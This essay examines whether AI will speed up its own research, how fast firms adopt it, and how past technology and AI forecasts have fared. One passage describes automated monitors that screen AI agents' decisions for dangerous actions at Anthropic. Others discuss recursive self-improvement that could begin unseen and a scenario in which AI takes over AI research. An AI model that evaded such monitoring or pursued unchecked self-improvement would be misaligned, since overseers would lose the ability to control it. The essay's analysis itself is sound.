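Economists often describe research with a simple formula. If $A$ is the existing stock of knowledge and $R$ is research effort, then

$$\text{new knowledge per year} = R \times A^{\varphi}$$

The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much old discoveries help with new ones. Dividing the rate at which new knowledge is produced by the existing stock, $A$, gives the growth rate of knowledge, $R \times A^{\varphi - 1}$. With constant effort, growth slows if $\varphi$ is below 1, holds steady if it equals 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the exponent has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

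AI could change this by making research effort depend on knowledge. Better methods produce better AI, which does more of the research. If effort is proportional to $A^{\theta}$, the total exponent becomes $\varphi + \theta$. The table shows how many years each doubling of knowledge takes if $\varphi$ is 0.5 and knowledge initially grows by 10 percent a year.

| Doubling | No help from AI (exponent 0.5) | Weak help (0.75) | Strong help (1.5) |
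|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.3 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Second | 11.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Third | 16.6 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| Fourth | 23.4 | 12.7 | 2.1 |

If AI helps research only weakly, every doubling comes sooner than it would have without AI, but growth still fades. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore does not by itself show that progress will accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a system can begin to amplify itself before anyone can see the acceleration, so a lack of visible acceleration does not rule out self-amplification. In its model, organisations that share their improvements can reach the point of self-amplification together even if none of them could do so alone. Cornish mines gained from sharing improvements in a similar way.

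In the last column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that knowledge becomes infinite after 20 years, which can't happen in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces such results to neglecting the time each pass through the loop takes. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if this time rapidly approaches zero, but AI developers need time to train and test each new model. Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

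### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI has passed the point where progress would keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
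- The effect of efficiency on ability is about 6.5 on their scale, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The effect of ability on research effort, $x$, is the increase in effort from one more point on the index. Almost nobody has measured it.

Acceleration sustains itself if

$$1 \times 6.5 \times x > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad x > 0.15$$

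Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive. For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since February 2025, when its benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), so the loop was not yet strong enough. Reaching 15 percent a point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

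The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But the 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be $\ln 10 / \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, which AI would already have passed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

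Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose that half the computation needed to train a model goes to steps that AI can improve and half to steps that it can't. If AI makes its half 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to that half can add almost nothing. Factory owners faced the same limit when electric motors saved them fuel, which was only a small part of their costs.

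Experiments may be another bottleneck. In 2024, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A laboratory that suddenly had ten times as many AI researchers would still have to wait for chips before testing their ideas, although it could choose more wisely which ideas to test.

Anthropic has published more direct evidence on how much AI contributes to AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI and means that AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. The company rated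 its own work from internal records, with help from its own models, so the exact percentage may be unreliable.

AI can do a large share of the work without producing an equally large gain in speed. If 26 percent of a laboratory's working time became instantaneous and nothing else changed, research would go $1/(1 - 0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, though METR's later estimate is close to a doubling.

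AI also seems much better at carrying out research than at deciding what counts as a good result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its findings. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. In a harder test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models have come out since, but the results suggest that the agents lacked judgement, which is harder to train because no program can mark the answers.

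### Fast for people, slow for firms

A factory owner in 1900 who wanted electric power needed motors, wiring and somebody to install them, while anyone with a phone can use a new chatbot on the day it comes out. Few American homes had electric light seventeen years after Edison began selling electricity, but about 1.2 billion people, or one in seven of the world's population, use ChatGPT every week less than four years after its release.

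American firms have moved more slowly. The share that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. That is quick compared with electric motors, but the figure counts any use of AI, much as the 1909 statistics counted every motor that turned an old overhead shaft. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

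Some firms became less productive when they first adopted AI, as the J-curve model predicts. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and older businesses had the largest losses. About a third of the older plants' losses came from dropping established ways of managing production. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

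These results are better evidence for a J-curve than the national figures, because they come from tracking individual plants. But the later growth appears only among firms that survived, and AI may never have become profitable for the firms that failed. Most of the data also predate ChatGPT. The initial loss may be smaller for office work, because drafting letters with a chatbot doesn't require changing equipment, as installing AI on a production line does.

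### The cost of checking

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks AI has a disadvantage that earlier digital tools mostly lacked. It may make convincing mistakes in the documents it writes, so somebody who understands the subject has to check them. Frey calls this the verification tax. A spreadsheet can work from bad figures but still adds them correctly, and a search engine finds documents that already exist.

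Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to write a short contract. With AI, instructions and drafting take 10 minutes. If checking the draft takes another 20, the lawyer finishes in half the time. But if checking requires the lawyer to reconstruct the reasoning behind every clause and takes 55 minutes, the job takes 65 minutes, which is longer than without AI.

The two main studies Frey cites found opposite effects on productivity. In customer support, where the questions were fairly standard and the answers easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced workers gained little. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

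That trial used tools from early 2025, and Frey relies on it too heavily for an article published in May 2026. In a later METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. This isn't decisive either, because the programmers in the trial had also believed that AI was speeding them up. The newer tools are clearly better at writing code, but the survey doesn't show how much of the time saved remains after people check the results.

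The national figures give Frey some support. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. After the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder, growth over the year was only 0.2 percent. One year of weak growth is little evidence about the next ten, and growth would also be weak in the early part of a J-curve.

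Frey's bottleneck, the need to check AI's work, makes AI more like electricity than he suggests. He wants audit trails, clear standards of care and rules on who is responsible for mistakes, and he thinks these will take longer to build than the next AI model. Factories adopting electricity likewise had to wait for redesigned machine tools and cheap power from outside suppliers. The cost of checking should fall fastest where a computer can test the answer, as it can with much software, so the delay may differ greatly between types of work, which an average for the whole economy would hide.

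### If AI replaces labour in general

Faster research and faster diffusion would make AI an unusually quick general-purpose technology. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) thinks AI is beginning to look like a general-purpose technology, and that the effects of such technologies typically unfold gradually and at different times in different places. But he thinks it could instead be a *revolutionary technology* if it eventually replaces human labour in most domains. Its closest precedents would then be the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

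Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar distinction. They note that electricity and the internal combustion engine changed many parts of life without changing the nature of civilisation the way farming had. They also separate general-purpose technologies from those that transform a single important field, as nuclear weapons transformed war. Steam power fits both sides of their main distinction, since it was a general-purpose technology and also part of the Industrial Revolution.

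It matters a great deal whether AI can do most work or all of it. In their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume that different tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. Suppose that AI does a share $s$ of all work at a fraction $c$ of its former cost. Ignoring the time people need to change jobs and any shortage of machines, their assumption implies that output rises by a factor of

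$$\frac{1}{\left(s\sqrt{c} + 1 - s\right)^2}$$

If AI makes half of all work 100 times cheaper, output rises 3.3-fold. Even if it made that half free, output would only quadruple, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI makes 90 percent of work 100 times cheaper, output rises 28-fold, and if it does so for all work, 100-fold. The last few tasks that need people therefore hold back much of the potential gain. Earlier technologies always left many such tasks, so we can't use their record to predict what happens when few or none remain.

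Putting AI in Garfinkel's revolutionary category does not make a fast change more likely. Of the category's two members, farming took thousands of years to spread and Britain's industrialisation took about a century. Both are evidence that a technology can have an enormous effect, but a forecast that AI will have one within ten years needs other evidence, such as the speed of recent progress in AI.

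### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI belongs in the same category as earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call all of these normal, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, through the same slow process as those technologies.

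They distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build with them and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very fast while products and adoption lag behind. Developers make products reliable partly by learning from real use, which is slow where mistakes are dangerous, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Organisations, laws and habits then limit adoption. On this view, even an AI that sped up AI research would mostly speed up progress in methods, which is already the fastest stage.

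Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to large numbers of users. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They consider comparisons with the early spread of personal computers misleading, because a computer was expensive and trying a chatbot costs almost nothing. The survey is now old, but the objection applies equally to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom may ask it only a few questions.

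Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument about labour by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical work and many people moved to operating and supervising the machines. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and controlling AI. Anthropic's figures fit this so far, since a person supervises even the work that Claude leads.

However, AI also does some of the supervision. At Anthropic in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at once. Mint reports that automated monitors screened more than a billion of their decisions that month for dangerous actions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. This monitoring was for safety, and staff presumably checked the quality of the work separately. Still, it shows that AI, unlike a steam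 engine, can take over some of the control work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to keep people employed.

Their case is therefore stronger on diffusion than on labour. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agrees with them about diffusion. He told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that he expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to "make its way into the economy more slowly".

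### What people want

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting unmet human needs, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity is now essential, but generating it makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing makes up about 0.5 percent.

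Coyle expects the same of AI. If it makes many kinds of mental work cheap, spending will move to whatever remains scarce, which she guesses will be human relationships, trust and things made by hand. The formula above gives a similar result. If AI makes half of all work 100 times cheaper, that half's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent.

This is a good argument against judging a technology's importance by the size of its industry, but it doesn't show that AI will have little effect on growth, since output still rose 3.3-fold in the example. Electricity contributed substantially to American growth in the 1920s, before it became too ordinary to notice. Coyle's prediction about relationships assumes that people will keep preferring human company and handmade goods when machines offer a cheap substitute. They probably will for some things, but nobody knows how much of the economy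 those things will make up.

Coyle is partly responding to the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who do not assign them probabilities. The table combines Coyle's growth figures with the shares of work and the effects on GDP and unemployment reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Annual GDP growth | Unemployment |
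|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | 15.4% | Nearly 12% |

Growth without AI would be about 2 percent a year, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point, close to what steam contributed at its best in Britain. The substantial scenario adds more than three points, nearly twice what computers and telecommunications contributed in their best years, and the extreme scenario adds more than seven times what they contributed. The comparison is rough because the historical figures measure output per worker or per hour, but only the modest scenario lies within the range of the older technologies. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's likely abilities, use and effects on work, the median answers produced results close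 to the substantial scenario.

The small effects of AI that economists have measured so far don't favour any of the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues note that they could mean either that AI's effects will stay modest or that a much larger change has only just begun. In their model, the scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027.

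## How forecasts of technology and of AI have turned out

We can't yet tell which of the scenarios for 2030 will be most accurate, but many older forecasts can now be checked. Researchers have checked several hundred, mostly about technology in general. Few forecasts of AI can be checked yet, and most of those that can are about what AI can do, not how it changes the economy.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

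In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight people from science and industry rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting a forecast as accurate.

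Accuracy varied greatly by field. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, including the widespread use of computers in business and television direct from satellites. In every other field, fewer than about half were right. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation. Albright thinks the forecasts on computers and communication were more accurate because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so.

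In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) adds that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened in transport, materials or drugs, and too little only in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's result, because his judges assessed whether an innovation had arrived. A forecaster who expected computers in business but greatly underestimated how good they would become was still judged fully correct.

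Some forecasts failed because people didn't adopt a technology that already existed. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. An American nuclear test had already dug a crater about 1,280 feet wide in 1962, but the judges rated this forecast among the four worst. Kay gives the example of the automated grocery store, which he thought feasible in 1998 but unwanted.

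Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives two readings of this in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). They may have expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or they may have thought that most of the items had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. He prefers the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83 percent, so anything on the main list should have had a higher chance than that.

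The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), shows how costly this confidence was. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a 90 percent chance and 45 percent of them occurred, they scored

$$0.45 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.55 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.45$$

Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

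### Why success rates range from 14 to 76 percent

Later studies used other forecasts and other tests. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) checked whether technologies arrived close to the predicted year. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by one of the same researchers, examined forecasts at least ten years ahead, about the economy and population as well as technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined predictions about ground warfare that five writers had made in the 1990s, one of them in a novel.

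| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | An average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event came within 30 percent of the predicted time | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 | The same rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

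The military forecasters look much better than the others mainly because their test was easier. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this forecast as entirely right. Under the 30 percent rule, it would fail, because the weapon had to arrive within about seven years of 2020.

Kott and Perconti also did not require an army to use the technology, only that somebody in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into experimental use. They chose this test because a new weapon may go unused for years until an army needs it in a war. Their result is therefore about capability and provides almost no information about adoption.

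Forecasts of information technology again did best. Kott and Perconti's ten assessors, all senior US Army scientists, gave an average of 0.87 to the forecasts on sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, and 0.65 to those on weapons, vehicles and protection. The lowest category, weapons that hit targets in direct view, averaged 0.50, but it had only nine forecasts. Four of them formed two contradictory pairs, such as one forecast that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and another that they would not, and such a pair averages about 0.5 whatever happens.

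The study also did not count technologies that the five writers failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this limitation profound, because a country that prepares only for the predicted weapons can still lose to an enemy with an unpredicted weapon.

### Which methods did better

In Mullins's collection, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for models, 30 percent for scenarios and 16 percent for expert opinion. These rates may overstate the advantage of extrapolating from trends, because two of them depend heavily on single documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and their failures may reflect the questions in that study as much as the method. Half of the successes for quantitative trends came from one NASA report on space. Without it, the rate for trends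 falls to 19 out of 52, or 37 percent, which is no better than the rate for models.

Mullins tested whether any forecasting method was clearly worse than random guessing, which would have succeeded an estimated 21 percent of the time, and concludes that every method did better. The test doesn't show this, because a method can also pass when it has too few forecasts to reveal a difference. Expert opinion passed even though its success rate was below 21 percent.

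In Fye and colleagues' study, expert forecasts predicted the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting the dates. This fits the transistor, whose arrival was hard to date.

The two studies differ on the accuracy of long forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply beyond ten years, while Mullins found success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20. The 30 percent rule makes these results hard to interpret because it allows three years of error on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate in Mullins's collection, at 18 percent, compared with 37 percent for technology forecasts.

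Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study and later warned against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes one of the study's errors. A 1975 forecast described the equipment that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was apparently correct, but the study treated it as a prediction of when the stations would first have that equipment. Because they already had it in 1972, the study scored the forecast as wrong by 13 years.

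He also found more general problems with such track records. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and nobody had recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted. A success rate of 35 percent could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the questions were. The studies agree that forecasts about computers did better than most others, which is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting AI. But Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts were about equipment that already existed and was improving, while many forecasts of AI are about systems nobody has built.

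### Early predictions of human-level AI

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that hype about AI peaked from 1956 to about 1973, and that some of the best-known predictions from that period are less extreme than people make out. He was examining the common claim that AI researchers have promised too much ever since the field began, which people use as a reason to discount what they promise now.

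Some early AI forecasts were unjustifiably optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion 40 years later, in 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be improving themselves explosively by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, 16 years later than his first date.

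Simon's most quoted prediction, made in 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, however, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine famously quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

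A 1972 survey better shows what the field as a whole believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which few people would say had the general intelligence of an adult. So more than half of the scientists were probably too optimistic, but a large minority was not.

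Muehlhauser found that after 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that followed hand-written rules to do one narrow job. Some were commercially successful, including one that saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

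This history therefore contains only one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI. The individual predictions are also less independent than they look, because three groups of people made about 70 percent of those in the collection Muehlhauser examined. Forecasters have good reason to be wary of confident dates, but a single episode is a weak basis for assuming that current forecasts are too early.

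### Two recent forecasts of what AI can do

Recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, recorded a median forecast of 14 percent for a score on a hard coding benchmark, and the actual score was 33 percent. The comparison is approximate because the actual score may come from a different set of problems than the forecasters had in mind.

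A score more than twice as high as expected sounds like a large error, but AI has been improving so fast that it may amount to only a few months. In the simple version of METR's curve, a model's odds of success on a given task rise in proportion to its time horizon. The odds implied by 14 percent are $0.14/0.86 \approx 0.16$, and those implied by 33 percent are $0.33/0.67 \approx 0.49$, or about three times as high. If the horizon doubles every four months, the forecasters were behind by about

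$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research. When the group later graded the early part, it estimated that progress had typically run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A later estimate was closer to 75 percent.

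In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028. At 75 percent, it would take about 31 months, until November 2027. This extrapolation is crude because in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, and slower early progress would delay that acceleration too. Even so, by this measure the scenario overstated the speed of progress by much less than its critics might have expected. The pace so far doesn't test the scenario's most dramatic claims, which are about what happens after AI can do AI research.

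### Why the biological anchors forecast was too slow

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a different method to forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her report is known as "biological anchors" because it starts from biology:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs, and use this to guess how much computing it would take to train a comparable AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra considered several guesses, from the computation a child's brain performs while growing up to that of the whole of evolution.
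2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce this requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly falling chip prices and rising budgets will increase the amount of computing that developers can afford.
4. Find the year in which they can afford enough.

Her median date was about 2050. She moved it to about 2040 in 2022.

The calculation depends heavily on the rates in steps 2 and 3. Suppose that the requirement is $G$ times what developers can afford today, that affordable computing grows by a factor of $c$ a year, and that algorithms become $a$ times as efficient each year. The wait in years is

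$$\frac{\log G}{\log (c \times a)}$$

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, which makes $a$ about 1.3, far below the more recent estimate of about 3. The table shows how this difference changes the date if $G$ is a trillion and $c$ is 1.9, round numbers chosen to give a result close to Cotra's.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Wait from 2020 | Date |
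|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year, close to Cotra's assumption | 31 years | 2051 |
| 1.7 times a year, the rate in the study she relied on | 24 years | 2044 |
| 3 times a year, a recent estimate | 16 years | 2036 |

One writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten blames the forecast's error on its assumed rate of algorithmic progress and says almost everything else in the model was more or less correct. By his account, Cotra used the only study of algorithmic progress available at the time and rounded its estimate down. Even if she had rounded up, the forecast would still have been far too late.

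Another participant suspects that social pressure also played a part. He suggests that if the rate had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted other assumptions until the answer looked reasonable again. He points out that her 2022 revision listed about five reasons for an earlier date, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. The revision shows that the model could be adjusted, but not that anyone made adjustments to reach a respectable answer. He acknowledges that his suspicion is hard to disprove.

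Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so it is too early to say that 2050 was the wrong date. Critics can only say that one of the forecast's main inputs was far too low and that better figures would have given an earlier date. The forecast went wrong in much the same way as an extrapolation from a short record, because although Cotra's model of brains and budgets was detailed, its date depended on a trend that researchers had barely begun to measure.

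### Crawford's forecast after two years

Jason Crawford forecast how quickly AI would be adopted and, unlike Cotra, based his forecast on older technologies. In October 2024 he argued at Roots of Progress that the transition to AI would probably take decades, because the transitions to engines and electric motors had. He agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected large gains eventually but only modest ones in the next few years. Crawford still found sustained economic growth of more than 10 percent a year plausible in the long run.

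He argued, in part, that AI, like Newcomen's engine, still lacked many things it needed. The table compares his list with the state of AI in late 2026. The verdicts are rough because there is no agreed way to measure "little memory" or "scant ability to plan".

| What Crawford said in October 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers were still adapting AI to use outside sources of data | Mostly solved: chatbots routinely search the web and users' own files |
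| They were still adapting it to use tools such as a browser | Partly solved: agents can operate a browser, but less dependably than they write code |
| It had little memory | Partly solved: products save notes between conversations, but the model itself usually doesn't learn from them |
| It could hardly plan | Much improved: the best models complete some software tasks that take people 16 hours |
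| It could hardly check facts | Partly solved: models can look things up but still make convincing mistakes |
| It was unsuitable where reliability is critical | Still largely true: OpenAI's agents succeed at fewer than half of research tasks that take two to four hours |

Crawford expected all of these improvements "with time" and gave no dates, so none of this shows he was wrong. But it took about 70 years to get from Newcomen's engine to one that turned machinery well, and about 90 to one light enough for a vehicle. AI developers have made large advances on most of Crawford's list in two years. If poor technology was the main reason steam took so long, steam is a bad guide to how long AI will take.

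His other example, the electric motor, holds up better. Firms still need to reorganise despite AI's progress since 2024, and most executives report no effect on productivity so far.

The main part of the forecast, that the transition will take decades, cannot yet be judged. If "decades" means at least twenty years, nobody can confirm it before 2044, although a sudden transformation could refute it much sooner. The modest gains so far fit Cowen's view but would also be likely if the transition took ten years. Suppose that the chance of seeing only modest gains by now was 90 percent if the transition takes decades and 75 percent if it takes ten years. Someone who started with even odds should now believe in decades with a probability of

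$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 55\%$$

Two years of modest gains should therefore change a forecaster's mind very little.

### Adoption compared with capability

Forecasts based on the history of other technologies seem to have done somewhat better on adoption than on capability. The best example is Paul David's comparison of computers with electric motors. American productivity growth picked up about five years after he made it, but the boom soon faded, so the comparison was a better guide to the delay before the gains than to how long they would last. Crawford's forecast is consistent with events so far but has hardly been tested.

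The same kind of history has been less useful for forecasting AI's capabilities. The history of steam engines gives no reason to expect that AI would learn to use tools and complete long tasks within two years. The early history of AI is no better a guide, since someone who expected another disappointment like that of the 1970s would have badly underestimated recent progress. Trends in AI's own performance are a better starting point, as past prices were for solar panels. Forecasters can still misjudge the rate of progress, as Cotra did.

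The evidence for this difference is very thin. It rests on one success, one forecast that is still open and a few errors about AI's abilities. David's forecast is also famous partly because it came true. A forecaster who expects little economic change within two or three years will nearly always be right, whatever the technology, while forecasts of AI benchmarks can be proved wrong within months.

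None of the retrospective studies settles the matter, because none scored capability and adoption separately by the same rule. Kott and Perconti mention TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. It reports that its forecasts ten years ahead were off by about three years in one direction and one in the other. That accuracy would be impressive, but the project's own founder published the result, and the judges apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached 30 percent.

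Dated predictions that nobody edits later would be better evidence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set on self-driving cars, AI and space travel in January 2018. As Brooks (2019) explains in *Predictions Scorecard*, he left the originals unchanged, including the typing errors, and plans to grade them every January. The last predictions are due in 2050.
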